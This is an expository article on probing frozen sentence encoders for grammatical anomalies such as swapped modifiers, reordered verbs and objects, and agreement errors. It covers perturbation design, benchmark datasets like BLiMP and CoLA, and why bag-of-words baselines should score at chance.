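# Probing sentence encoders for anomalous word order and agreement

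## Sentence encoders, probes and grammatical anomalies

The sentence "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike" breaks a rule of standard English if "rides" is changed to "ride". Computer systems that process language usually begin by converting a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and researchers use probing to test whether that vector contains information about such errors. They corrupt thousands of ordinary sentences according to a fixed rule, convert the originals and the corrupted versions into vectors, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, used the bicycle sentence to illustrate four such corruptions, three of word order and one of verb agreement, and tested five widely used systems on them.

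### Encoders and embeddings

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence of any length into a vector of fixed length, called a sentence embedding. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) built encoders whose embeddings had between 100 and 1,000 coordinates. Other programs use the embedding as input for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review or finding documents on a similar subject. The simplest method of making an embedding is to average the vectors of the individual words. This "bag of words" method ignores word order, so "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat" get the same embedding. The coordinates of an embedding have no labels, so a person can't interpret them by reading the numbers.

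Most other encoders belong to one of two families. A recurrent network processes words one after another and updates a running state at each step. A common variant, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), has gates that control how much of the old state is kept. The embedding can be the state after the last word or a combination of the states from all positions. A transformer processes all the words in parallel through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every word's vector using information from other words, so the first and last words of a long sentence can affect each other directly. The output is one vector per word, which must then be reduced to one per sentence. Wu and Ettinger averaged the vectors from the last layer. In language models that generate text from left to right, a word's vector depends only on that word and those before it, so researchers often use the vector at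 the final punctuation mark, which can reflect the whole sentence. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, did this for most of their tests on 25 such models.

### What a classifier can show about a vector

An encoder gets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from training on a task such as translation or predicting missing words. In a probing experiment, researchers freeze the encoder, which means they keep its weights unchanged while they train the classifier. Otherwise, the training would change the encoder they are trying to measure.

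In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) flipped the number of the verb in half of their training sentences, labelled every sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, and trained an LSTM on the labels without freezing any of its weights. Its error rate was 2.5%. A small LSTM can therefore learn to spot agreement errors from labelled sentences, but this does not show whether an encoder trained for another purpose produces vectors that contain the same information.

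A probe is a classifier trained on a frozen encoder's vectors, so whatever it uses to sort new sentences has to come from those vectors. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, give the example of a probe for tense: if it can sort sentences into past and present from their embeddings alone, the embeddings contain readable information about tense. Adi and colleagues state the converse, that if no classifier can learn a property from the vectors, the vectors do not encode it, or not in a useful way. The converse is harder to establish, because a probe may fail only because it is the wrong kind of classifier.

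A probe's success also needs careful interpretation, because a sufficiently powerful classifier might work out a property from other information in the vector. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) therefore used a single hidden layer, to test only what a simple classifier could extract.

A probing classifier can also score above chance without using the sentence embedding, as Adi and colleagues found early on. They gave a classifier the embedding of a sentence together with the vectors of two of its words, and asked which word came first. With embeddings from their largest LSTM, the classifier was correct 91% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With bag-of-words embeddings, which contain no word order, it still reached 70%. That score dropped by only about three percentage points when the researchers withheld the sentence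 embedding and supplied just the two words. The classifier had mostly learned which English words tend to precede which. Ettinger and colleagues used this result to design a check on test sentences. If averaged word vectors score above chance on a task meant to require word order, the sentences contain some other cue to the answer.

Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) were interested in composition, the way the meaning of a sentence follows from its parts. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, they proposed sentence sets such as "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor", which use the same words in different roles. In a first trial, the classifier had to decide whether a school was doing something or having something done to it. It performed at chance with averaged word vectors and scored 91% with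 Skip-thoughts, a recurrent encoder trained to predict the neighbouring sentences in a book. But those sentences varied only between active and passive, so a crude rule about word order could have been enough. The 2018 study added relative clauses and tested the classifier on combinations of noun and verb that were absent from its training data. The score with Skip-thoughts fell to between 62% and 63%. The task differed somewhat between the two studies, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the drop shows how much a good score can depend on easy sentences.

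Conneau and colleagues introduced corrupted sentences to this line of work. In three of their ten probing tasks, a classifier had to recognise altered text, such as sentences with two adjacent words swapped. They used the alterations to study what embeddings retain about syntax and meaning, while Wu and Ettinger studied the anomalies themselves.

### Why comparing probabilities is a different test

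Another approach uses language models, which assign probabilities to words and strings of words. Linzen and colleagues gave such a model the beginning "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probability of *are* with that of *is*. The verb has to agree with *keys*, but the nearer noun, *cabinet*, is singular. Their LSTM language model chose wrongly in 6.78% of all cases and did worse than chance on the hardest ones, where several misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes later, better results from Gulordava and colleagues, whose LSTMs, trained only to predict the next word, reached high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

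Wu and Ettinger reject the inference that a model which favours *are* must also register *is* as an error. The test only compares the probabilities of the two verbs, and the model computes both from the words before the verb, which contain no error. The test therefore doesn't show whether the embedding of the complete sentence "The keys to the cabinet is here" marks it as faulty. The wrong verb could affect the embedding in the same way as any other singular verb, without indicating that it clashes with its subject.

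Some studies instead compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, usually a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. The model then does process the error, but the result is still a ranking of two candidates, whereas a probe has to classify each sentence's vector on its own. Probability is poorly suited to classifying single sentences because it also depends on how likely the message is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", which are equally grammatical, though people on Earth have far more occasion to mention one moon than several. No fixed probability cut-off will separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones if subject matter also shifts the probability.

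Probes and comparisons of string probabilities can disagree. Li and Kim applied both methods to the same minimal pairs. Comparing probabilities worked better in small models, by up to 13.4 percentage points, while the probe worked better in some large models, by up to 6.9. Some grammatical phenomena were easier to detect with the probe in nearly every model, others with probabilities. Li and Kim regard the two as complementary measures, which seems right because a model's vectors may contain a distinction that has little effect on its output.

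One can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, but the model then has to handle the question as well as the sentence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did not use this method as a main point of comparison in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, partly because earlier work had found that such questions can underestimate what a model has learned.

### Grammaticality, acceptability and plausibility

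"Something is wrong with this sentence" can mean at least three things, and much of the later argument about probes depends on which of them a classifier detects.

Grammaticality is whether a sentence obeys the rules of the language. "A man ride a bike" does not, even though nobody would misunderstand it.

Acceptability is how natural a sentence seems to speakers. Li and Kim explain that grammaticality contributes to it, but so do other factors. A sentence can therefore break a rule and still sound tolerable to many readers. Wang and colleagues discuss the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical because the verb should agree with *key*. People often produce such sentences when a plural noun stands next to the verb, and Linzen and colleagues note that the same confusion appears when people judge sentences.

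A sentence is plausible if the situation it describes is likely. Ettinger and colleagues give an example of a sentence that is implausible but grammatical: "The turquoise giraffe recited the sonnet but did not forgive the flight attendant." Any reader can work out what supposedly happened.

A corruption meant to damage one of these can easily damage another. Swapping the two main nouns of the bicycle sentence gives "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man". The verb agrees and the word order is normal for English. The sentence is odd mainly because bicycles don't wear scarves or ride people, so a classifier that flags it may be responding to an unlikely event rather than to faulty grammar.

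Human judgments are uneven in the same way. Conneau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether sentences from their altered sets were acceptable. The majority verdict matched the label for 98% of sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. It matched for 81.2% of sentences with a noun or verb replaced by another of similar frequency in context. Some of these replacements produced acceptable sentences, such as one in which a character pulls out a large round onion instead of a cork.

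### Why detection is not a foregone conclusion

None of the five encoders in Wu and Ettinger's main experiments learned from sentences labelled as right or wrong. InferSent learned to classify whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Skip-thoughts learned to predict adjacent sentences. GenSen combined that task with inference, translation and parsing. Parsing involves explicit syntax, but the training data did not mark errors. The two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, learned to fill in words hidden from a text, and BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence comes directly after another. For most of these tasks, it is hard to say in advance why a sentence's vector should contain information about whether the sentence has an error.

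Adi and colleagues scrambled the words of their test sentences and encoded the result with an LSTM trained to reproduce its input. A classifier could recover the word order almost as well as from natural sentences, so this kind of encoder can preserve the order "scarf yellow" without marking it as unusual. Skip-thoughts depended more on normal English order. On scrambled text, its accuracy on word order fell from 81.1% to 76.5%, and its accuracy on sentence length fell from 82.1% to 68.2%. This decline does not show that its vectors identify the input as odd.

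There are also reasons to expect a signal. Wu and Ettinger suggest that oddities may occur together in real text, so detecting that a passage is already irregular would help a model predict words. Li and Kim consider a similar explanation, by analogy with the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and that a model can use this pattern to predict text better. Nobody has yet established whether grammatical errors cluster in training data in the same way. Training text may also include grammar lessons and linguistics papers with examples marked as wrong. Wu and Ettinger's results ranged from chance to about 95% accuracy, depending on the encoder and the kind of error.

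### The procedure step by step

1. Choose a perturbation, that is, a rule-governed change meant to make a sentence anomalous. Wu and Ettinger swapped nouns with their modifiers, verbs with their objects, and the main nouns of subject and object, and in a fourth task changed the verb so that it disagreed with its subject.
2. Apply the rule to a large collection of ordinary sentences and label each version "normal" or "perturbed". Both versions of a sentence go into the same portion of the data, so that the classifier never trains on one and meets the other in the test.
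3. Run every sentence through the frozen encoder and store the embeddings. Do the same with averaged word vectors, which serve as the bag-of-words baseline.
4. Train the classifier on the embeddings and labels of the training portion.
5. Measure its accuracy on the held-out sentences. With equal numbers of normal and perturbed sentences, guessing yields 50%, and on a pure reordering task the baseline should score no higher.
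6. Test the trained classifier on a kind of error that was absent from its training. Good accuracy here, known as transfer, would suggest a general anomaly signal rather than a cue tied to one perturbation.
7. Look for other explanations of the score, such as the rough positions of words, the probability of the whole string or the plausibility of the event.

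## Choosing which anomalies to create

The choice of perturbation limits what can be learned from a good score. If the corrupted sentences break several rules at once, or none, a classifier may be able to separate them from the originals, but its success reveals little about grammar. Some researchers corrupt sentences at random, others target a single grammatical relation, and others use sentence pairs from templates or examples that linguists have already judged.

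### Random corruptions

Conneau and colleagues used three corruptions that don't target any particular construction. Bigram shift (BShift) swaps two neighbouring words chosen at random, as in "What you are doing out there?"

"Semantic odd man out" (SOMO) replaces a random noun or verb with another. For example, a sentence that ended "I wanted to know if it was real or a ploy" now ends "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful". The sentence is still grammatical but makes little sense. The new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are roughly as frequent as the original pairs. "A spoonful" is a normal phrase, so looking for rare word pairs won't reveal the replacement.

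Coordination inversion (CoordInv) swaps the order of two coordinate clauses. For example, one original sentence has the clause "They might be only memories" before the word "but" and the clause "I can still feel each one" after it. The altered version has the two clauses the other way round. Both versions are grammatical, but the altered one is slightly awkward because "each one" comes before any mention of memories. Conneau and colleagues class SOMO and CoordInv as semantic tasks, and note that CoordInv often requires an understanding of discourse coherence.

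That leaves BShift as the only syntactic task of the three, and a random swap is a crude test of syntax. "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike" has nine words and eight pairs of neighbours. Five of these pairs include the article "a". A classifier that learned only that "a" does not come directly before a verb form or at the end of a sentence would catch four of those five swaps. Swapping "yellow" and "scarf" reverses an adjective and its noun. Swapping "scarf" and "rides" gives "a yellow rides scarf a bike", which mixes words from the subject and the verb phrase. BShift treats all of these as the same error, so its score can't show which kinds of error the embedding captures. It also never moves a phrase such as "a bike" as a unit. Even a simple baseline that used only words and word pairs beat chance on it.

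Random corruption is still useful for making large training sets. Wang and colleagues inserted, deleted and shuffled words at random for this reason, since sets curated by people are often small and costly.

### Four targeted perturbations

Wu and Ettinger designed each of their perturbations around one grammatical relation. They kept the words of the sentence the same, apart from the verb endings in Agree-Shift. The bicycle sentence changes as follows:

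- Mod-Noun swaps a noun and its modifier and leaves any article in place: "A man wearing a scarf yellow rides a bike."
- Verb-Ob puts the object before the verb: "A man wearing a yellow scarf a bike rides."
- SubN-ObN swaps the head nouns of the subject and the object, meaning the main noun of each phrase: "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man."
- Agree-Shift changes a present-tense verb so that it disagrees with its subject in number: "A man wearing a yellow scarf ride a bike."

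A parse tree shows how words combine into phrases and phrases into a sentence. Here is a simplified tree for the original, with the affected parts marked:

```
Sentence
├── Noun phrase (subject)
│   ├── a
│   ├── man                    <- SubN-ObN: swaps with "bike"
│   └── Modifying phrase
│       ├── wearing
│       └── Noun phrase
│           ├── a
│           ├── yellow         <- Mod-Noun: swaps with "scarf"
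│           └── scarf
└── Verb phrase
    ├── rides                  <- Verb-Ob: swaps with "a bike"
    │                             Agree-Shift: becomes "ride"
    └── Noun phrase (object)
        ├── a
        └── bike               <- SubN-ObN: swaps with "man"
```

The hierarchical level of a swap depends on the smallest phrase that contains both swapped parts. This is the noun phrase "a yellow scarf" for Mod-Noun, the verb phrase "rides a bike" for Verb-Ob, and the whole sentence for SubN-ObN.

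Mod-Noun and Verb-Ob both swap adjacent parts of a phrase, and in this example both phrases are three words long. Mod-Noun swaps two words inside a noun phrase, while Verb-Ob moves a whole noun phrase to the other side of its verb. Wu and Ettinger found the comparison informative because, if a probe detects one anomaly better than the other, the distance between the swapped parts is unlikely to be the main reason.

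The two errors also differ in how much of the sentence a reader needs to see. "A scarf yellow" looks wrong on its own, but "a bike rides" could begin a valid sentence, such as "A bike rides more smoothly on new tyres". Even "a yellow scarf a bike rides" can be read as a scarf that a bike rides. The sentence becomes ungrammatical only when it ends without a main verb for "a man". Detecting Verb-Ob should therefore require more of the sentence, unless the classifier can use a shortcut, such as a verb just before the full stop.

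### What each perturbation violates

Mod-Noun breaks the English rule that an adjective normally comes before the noun it describes. But some modifiers are nouns, and swapping one with the noun it modifies may break no rule. "A school bus" becomes "a bus school", which could be a place where people learn to drive buses. Wu and Ettinger acknowledge that such swaps can leave a sentence acceptable, but they expect this to be rare because the rest of a long sentence usually makes the swap noticeable.

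Verb-Ob breaks the basic English order of subject, verb and object. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, tested the same rule on much simpler sentences. They combined ten subjects, two verbs and five objects into 100 sets and arranged each set in five orders. Only the order in "Bo read the book" counted as acceptable. "Bo the book read" has the Verb-Ob order. Sentences this short exclude most other sources of difficulty, but they are far less varied than ordinary text.

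Agree-Shift breaks the rule that a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number. It works only on verbs whose form shows number, which excludes most past-tense verbs. For example, "rode" is the same in "the man rode" and "the men rode."

SubN-ObN is different because it usually breaks no rule of word order or agreement, as in the bicycle sentence. To find the result odd, a reader has to work out who is doing what to whom and know which roles are likely. Wu and Ettinger describe the task as a test of argument structure, the way a verb combines with its subject and object, together with some world knowledge. A low score could therefore mean that the embedding doesn't contain the roles, or that it contains them but no information about which roles are likely.

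Whether such sentences count as unacceptable depends on how acceptability is defined. When Warstadt, Singh and Bowman collected linguists' examples, they kept semantic violations such as "Kim persuaded it to rain", including cases where a verb lacks the living participant it needs. They left out sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". SubN-ObN can produce both kinds. "Ride" normally requires a living rider, so the bicycle sentence is arguably a semantic violation. "Man bites dog", which Wu and Ettinger mention as a possible result of their swap, describes an unusual event but breaks no grammatical or semantic rule.

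The swap can also introduce an unintended grammatical error. If the subject and object differ in number, as in "Two men ride a bike", exchanging only the nouns gives "Two bike ride a men". A classifier could then detect the anomaly from "a men" without using the roles. To test roles alone, a researcher should use only sentences whose two nouns have the same number.

### Errors in English, normal elsewhere

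Two of these anomalies, Mod-Noun and Verb-Ob, create word orders that are standard in much of the world. Mod-Noun puts the adjective after the noun, as in the French "une écharpe jaune", literally "a scarf yellow". Dryer's *Order of Adjective and Noun* lists 879 languages in which the adjective usually follows the noun and 373 in which it comes first. Verb-Ob creates the order subject, object, verb. Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* counts 564 languages with this basic order and 488 with the English order. Dryer's *Relationship between the Order of Object and Verb* shows that the two features vary independently and that all four combinations are common. A language can therefore allow either order and forbid the other.

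This matters for encoders trained on several languages, which may have processed many sentences with a word order that is wrong in English but correct in another language. Wu and Ettinger compared an English-only encoder with versions of it trained on English and French or English and German. The bilingual versions did slightly better on Mod-Noun, Verb-Ob and Agree-Shift, and about the same on SubN-ObN. In this small comparison, training on a second language did not make English errors harder to detect.

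Agreement varies even within English. *Invariant present tense forms due to zero marking for the third person singular*, in the eWAVE atlas of English varieties, rates verbs without the final -s, as in "So she show up", as pervasive or obligatory in 26 varieties. These include East Anglian English, where people say "He like it". "A man ride a bike" is therefore an error only in standard English and in varieties with the same rule.

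For other languages, researchers should check that the altered form really is an error before they build a dataset. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) used treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated sentences, to measure how often subjects and verbs agree. In Dutch, when a plural subject precedes the verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time. In Turkish the figure is only 16.1%, because speakers may leave the plural ending off the verb. Changing a Turkish verb from plural to singular would therefore often produce another correct sentence, and a more common one. A model would lose points for correctly accepting it.

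### Pairs from templates

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, covers many more kinds of error than the few in Wu and Ettinger's method. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 grammatical contrasts, grouped into 12 broader phenomena. A program then filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries to make 1,000 pairs for each contrast. One pair sets "These casseroles disgust Kayla" against the unacceptable "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Another tests where a question word may come from, with "Which bikes is John fixing?" and the unacceptable "Which is John fixing bikes?" A third tests words of quantity, with "No boy knew fewer than six guys" and the unacceptable "No boy knew at most six guys".

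The templates give close control over each contrast, since the two sentences in a pair have the same length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry. Writing the templates takes expert time, but a program can then generate any number of sentences from them. Validation used 6,700 human judgments and cost about $335, at 25 cents for five judgments. The majority of judges agreed with the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judges agreed 88.6% of the time.

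The program sometimes writes unnatural sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". The BLiMP paper defends these by arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability must come from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, doubt that grammar and plausibility can be separated so neatly. They cite evidence that implausible meanings can affect people's judgments of form, even when people only have to choose the better of two sentences.

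Their objection about structure is more serious for probing. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the verb directly follows the subject noun, so a model that looks only at adjacent words could choose correctly. The other two sets put a distracting noun in between, but the subject is still the first noun in the sentence. The rule "agree with the first noun" therefore works for all six. A thousand pairs from one template add new words but little new structure, and a high score may reflect a rule that would fail on ordinary text.

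### Sentences judged by linguists

Linguists have been writing unacceptable sentences for decades to support their arguments. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman gathered 10,657 examples from 23 publications, with the original acceptability judgments, into the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). The sources include textbooks, a reference work on verbs and a dissertation on question formation. The errors include faulty verb forms ("Maryann should leaving") and badly formed questions ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?"). The unacceptable sentences usually have one identifiable fault, because linguists wrote them to make a specific point.

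CoLA's anomalies are more varied than those produced by any single perturbation. People wrote its sentences, though most are short illustrations, unlike the sentences in a book or newspaper. The labels came with the examples, which saved much of the annotation work, but unsuitable examples still had to be removed by hand and rare words replaced. The number of examples is also limited by what linguists have published, whereas a researcher can use a perturbation rule to corrupt as many sentences as they can find.

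CoLA offers weaker control because many of its sentences have no matching partner, so acceptable and unacceptable examples can differ in vocabulary, length and topic. Also, 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, so a classifier could reach that accuracy by always answering "acceptable". When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted CoLA's label in 13% of cases. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or dialect differences.

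CoLA does not record which rule a bad sentence breaks. Warstadt and Bowman partly fixed this in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*. One of them labelled 1,043 sentences for 13 broad types of construction, such as questions and passives, and 59 narrower ones, so that they could compare a model's performance on each type. All three of their models had trouble with questions, in which words that belong together can stand far apart.

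The labels mark the constructions a sentence contains, which may have nothing to do with its error. A bad sentence with a passive and a question counts under both headings, even if only the question is faulty. The average sentence has 3.22 of the broad labels, and some constructions tend to occur together. The results can therefore suggest which constructions cause difficulty, but a controlled set of pairs is needed to confirm this. Warstadt and Bowman also fine-tuned two of their encoders, BERT and GPT, so the scores for those two don't come from probing frozen embeddings.

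### Newer sources of sentences

More recent datasets try to combine the control of templates with more natural sentences. Jumelet and colleagues made more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages by changing the form of one word in each of many real treebank sentences. The method is automatic and inexpensive once the treebanks exist, but their first release covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. According to their survey, others have translated English pairs, taken examples from linguistics journals or written pairs by hand. For each contrast in the Dutch set BLiMP-NL, researchers wrote ten pairs and checked 90 more from ChatGPT by hand.

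*LongTail-Swap* (2025) uses a language model to write the sentences for its agreement tests. It prompts the model for some in which the agreeing words are adjacent and some in which other words separate them. Changing the number of a noun to create a clash with "this" or "these" can also create a clash with the verb, and the pair then tests two rules at once. A program checks the finished sentences for such problems.

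A study can also draw on several collections. Li and Kim took their grammatical contrasts from seven existing benchmarks, including BLiMP and LI-Adger, a set of 4,066 examples from the linguistics literature. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger because its sentences vary in structure, have few distracting oddities of meaning, and come with judgments from many native speakers. Using several sources makes a result less likely to depend on the quirks of one template or author, although any single source may still have flaws.

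The best choice depends on the question:

| Research question | Suitable anomaly | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the embedding register disturbed local word order of any kind? | BShift | Mixes many different errors |
| Does it register the order of words within a noun phrase? | Mod-Noun | Some reversed compounds remain acceptable |
| Does it register the order of verb and object? | Verb-Ob | The position of the verb may give the error away |
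| Does it contain who did what to whom, and whether that is likely? | SubN-ObN | Most results are grammatical, and a low score has two possible causes |
| Does it register number agreement? | Agree-Shift | Needs verbs that show number; an error only in some varieties of English |
| Does it register a word that doesn't fit the meaning? | SOMO | Some replacements make sense |
| Does it register the order of ideas in a sentence? | CoordInv | Both orders are grammatical |
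| Which of many English rules does it reflect? | BLiMP pairs | Sentences within a set share a structure |
| Does it reflect linguists' judgments across many constructions? | CoLA | Weak control and no label for the cause of the error |
| Does it register agreement errors across languages? | MultiBLiMP pairs | Limited to agreement |

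## Generating sentence pairs without lexical giveaways

If corrupted sentences contain more rare words or more singular verbs than the originals, a classifier can separate the two groups without any information about grammar. Wu and Ettinger removed most of these cues by building both groups from the same words, but some remain, and other datasets contain stronger ones.

### From a corpus sentence to a labelled pair

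Wu and Ettinger took their ordinary sentences from MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for training systems to judge whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. They used only the premises, which come from existing texts and conversations, while crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to order. MultiNLI repeats a premise with several hypotheses, so they removed the repeats to keep the same sentence from appearing in both the training and the test data.

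A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, then assigned a tree to each premise. A second program searched the trees for the relevant structure and changed it. For SubN-ObN, it swapped only a subject and object directly under the root of the tree, so there was one swap per sentence. For the other three perturbations, it changed every instance in the sentence.

Suppose the bike in the example were red. Swapping only the first adjective and noun would give "A man wearing a scarf yellow rides a red bike", which contains both word orders. A classifier could then learn to detect the mixture instead of the wrong order. Swapping both pairs gives "a scarf yellow" and "a bike red", so the order is wrong throughout.

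The drawback is that some tasks have more errors per sentence than others. The mean number of changes per sentence was 1.69 for Mod-Noun, 1.97 for Verb-Ob, 1.0 for SubN-ObN and 1.97 for Agree-Shift. Verb-Ob had about 17% more than Mod-Noun, which could make its errors easier to detect whatever their type. Wu and Ettinger repeated the tests with one change per sentence and found the same basic patterns across tasks.

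Each original sentence has exactly one corrupted partner, so the two labels are equally common. Each task has about 71,000 sentences for training, 8,900 for development (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and 8,900, or about 4,450 pairs, for testing.

Putting one version of a sentence in the training set and the other in the test set could even push accuracy below chance. The two versions share their words and topic, so their embeddings are probably close together. A classifier that had partly memorised an original in training would tend to label its corrupted version in the test set as normal too.

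Conneau and colleagues avoided this problem in SOMO and CoordInv by never including both versions of a sentence. Their tasks have 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences, all from books and between 5 and 28 words long. Including only one version of each sentence lets a dataset of a given size cover twice as many different sentences. But the original and altered sentences then match in vocabulary, topic and length only on average, which weakens the most useful check on the data.

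### Why averaged word vectors must score 50%

Suppose a sentence has n words with the vectors v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. Its bag-of-words embedding is their average:

(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Averaging word vectors gives a reordered sentence the same embedding as the original, because the order of addition does not change a sum. For example, with the made-up vectors (4, 1) for "dogs", (0, 3) for "chase" and (2, 2) for "cats", both "dogs chase cats" and "dogs cats chase" have the average (2, 2).

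When both sentences in a pair have the same vector, a trained classifier gives them the same answer. One sentence is labeled "normal" and the other "perturbed", so the answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Accuracy on such pairs is therefore exactly 50%, for any classifier and any amount of training data. Wu and Ettinger got exactly this result on all three reordering tasks, with both types of classifier they tried.

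The baseline therefore tests the dataset, as Ettinger and colleagues intended. If it scores even 50.4% on a fully paired reordering task, something has gone wrong in the preparation. The program may have lost one sentence from some pairs or changed a word. For instance, if it reordered "an old man" and corrected the article to produce "a man old", it would replace "an" with "a" and break the guarantee.

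When a test set lacks complete pairs, a classifier that cannot tell the original sentence from the altered one scores 50% only on average. On BShift, Conneau and colleagues report 50.8% for averaged word vectors and 50.6% for a classifier that used only sentence length. Swapping two words changes neither the average nor the length, so both scores would be exactly 50% if the test set contained only complete pairs. It must therefore include some sentences without their partners. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of a guessing classifier's score is half a percentage point, so both results are compatible with guessing.

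### Why Agree-Shift can exceed 50%

Agree-Shift replaces one verb form with another, and "ride" and "rides" have different word vectors. The two versions of a sentence therefore have different average word vectors, so a classifier can in principle label both correctly.

How much a classifier can gain from the verb's number alone depends on the original text. Suppose every sentence has one present-tense verb, which is plural in a share p of the originals. A classifier could label every plural verb normal and every singular verb perturbed. This rule gets both versions of a sentence right when the original verb is plural and both wrong when it is singular, so its accuracy is p.

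Wu and Ettinger's original sentences have 1.044 plural verbs for every singular one, so p is about 51.1% and the rule is nearly useless. If singular verbs had been three times as common as plural ones, the opposite rule would have scored 75% without any information about subjects. A researcher with such a corpus should discard enough singular-verb sentences to make the two counts equal.

The bag-of-words baseline nevertheless scored 55.3% with logistic regression, a linear classifier, and 56.5% with a classifier that had one hidden layer. Wu and Ettinger attribute this to a slight bias in the verb forms. Verb forms can be balanced overall but imbalanced for individual verbs. If "depends" is much more common than "depend" in the originals, then "depend" is evidence of a corrupted sentence. The split keeps sentence pairs together but doesn't prevent this, because the same verbs can appear in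 the training and test sets. Conneau and colleagues, by contrast, used different target verb forms in the training and test sets for their tense task.

The other words in the sentence may also help the classifier. In the related task of identifying the subject's number, Conneau and colleagues found that a classifier could reach 82.1% accuracy from averaged word vectors alone. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the more common one in the sentence as a whole. "The men rides their bikes" mixes a singular verb with plural nouns, and the average keeps some trace of this mixture. A linear classifier adds the same contribution for "rides" whatever the other words are, while a hidden layer can respond to the combination, which may be why the hidden layer did slightly better.

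An encoder's score on Agree-Shift should therefore be compared with 56.5% instead of 50%. Even 56.5% may be too low. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, point out that large embeddings have an advantage because they give the classifier more adjustable weights. They used a random matrix to expand word vectors from 300 to 4,096 coordinates, then pooled them into one vector per sentence. Accuracy on a task of sorting questions by type rose from 81.5% to 88.8%. They conclude that a baseline should have as many coordinates as the encoder. A larger baseline makes no difference for pure reordering, because pooling still discards word order.

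### How other cues leak through

A bag-of-words accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, rules out cues from single words but not from neighbouring words, as the results of Conneau and colleagues on their three corruption tasks show.

| What the classifier received | BShift | SOMO | CoordInv |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence length | 50.6 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Single words | 49.5 | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| Words and word pairs | 63.8 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
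| Averaged word vectors | 50.8 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Embeddings from an untrained recurrent encoder | 70.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Embeddings from the same encoder, trained on English–French translation | 73.7 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Human majority verdict | 98.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 |

The word-pair classifier is a simple statistical model that learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of each group. It reached 63.8% on BShift because random swaps create unusual pairs, such as "new was" in "This new was information", an example from the conference slides of Conneau and colleagues. Some encoders did worse. A recurrent encoder trained like Skip-thoughts, with the final state as its embedding, scored 60.1%. That is well above chance, but it is poor evidence that the encoder captures syntax, because a model that uses only words and neighbouring pairs does better.

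The untrained encoder is a recurrent network with random weights. Its inputs are word vectors from earlier training, so it starts with some information about words. It makes the sentence embedding by taking the largest value in each coordinate across all positions. This encoder scored 73.3% on SOMO, and training the same architecture hardly helped. Six training tasks gave scores between 73.2% and 73.6%, and a seventh, inference, reduced the score to 62.1%. Because the untrained network did as well as the translation encoder, which scored 73.2%, we cannot conclude from that score that learning to translate taught the encoder to register misplaced words.

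Conneau and colleagues suggest that the architecture is inherently well suited to representing sentences. Random recurrent weights do mix information about neighbouring words and their positions, though position alone should not help when the replaced word can be anywhere. But the errors suggest that the classifier used something other than meaning. Of the sentences that people had also judged, 48% were intact. People called 62% intact, whereas the classifier called 83% modified. The classifier correctly labelled "I didn't come here to reunite you" as modified, since "reunite" had replaced "undermine", but people found the sentence acceptable, and it is hard to see what is wrong with it.

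The choice of untrained baseline matters too. An untrained network scored only 51.1% on SOMO when its final state served as the embedding. For a fair comparison, the baseline therefore needs the same architecture and the same method of making the sentence vector as the trained encoder.

The scores below 50% are also informative. The word-pair score of 39.9% on SOMO is much too low for guessing on 10,000 balanced sentences, and reversing every answer would give 60.1%. The words and labels must therefore be related in some way, although Conneau and colleagues take the result as confirmation that superficial cues don't reveal the replaced word. The likely cause is a rule that no replacement may recur across the training and test sets. A classifier would learn to treat a word that was often a replacement in training as a sign of modification, but in the test set that word could appear only as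 part of the original text.

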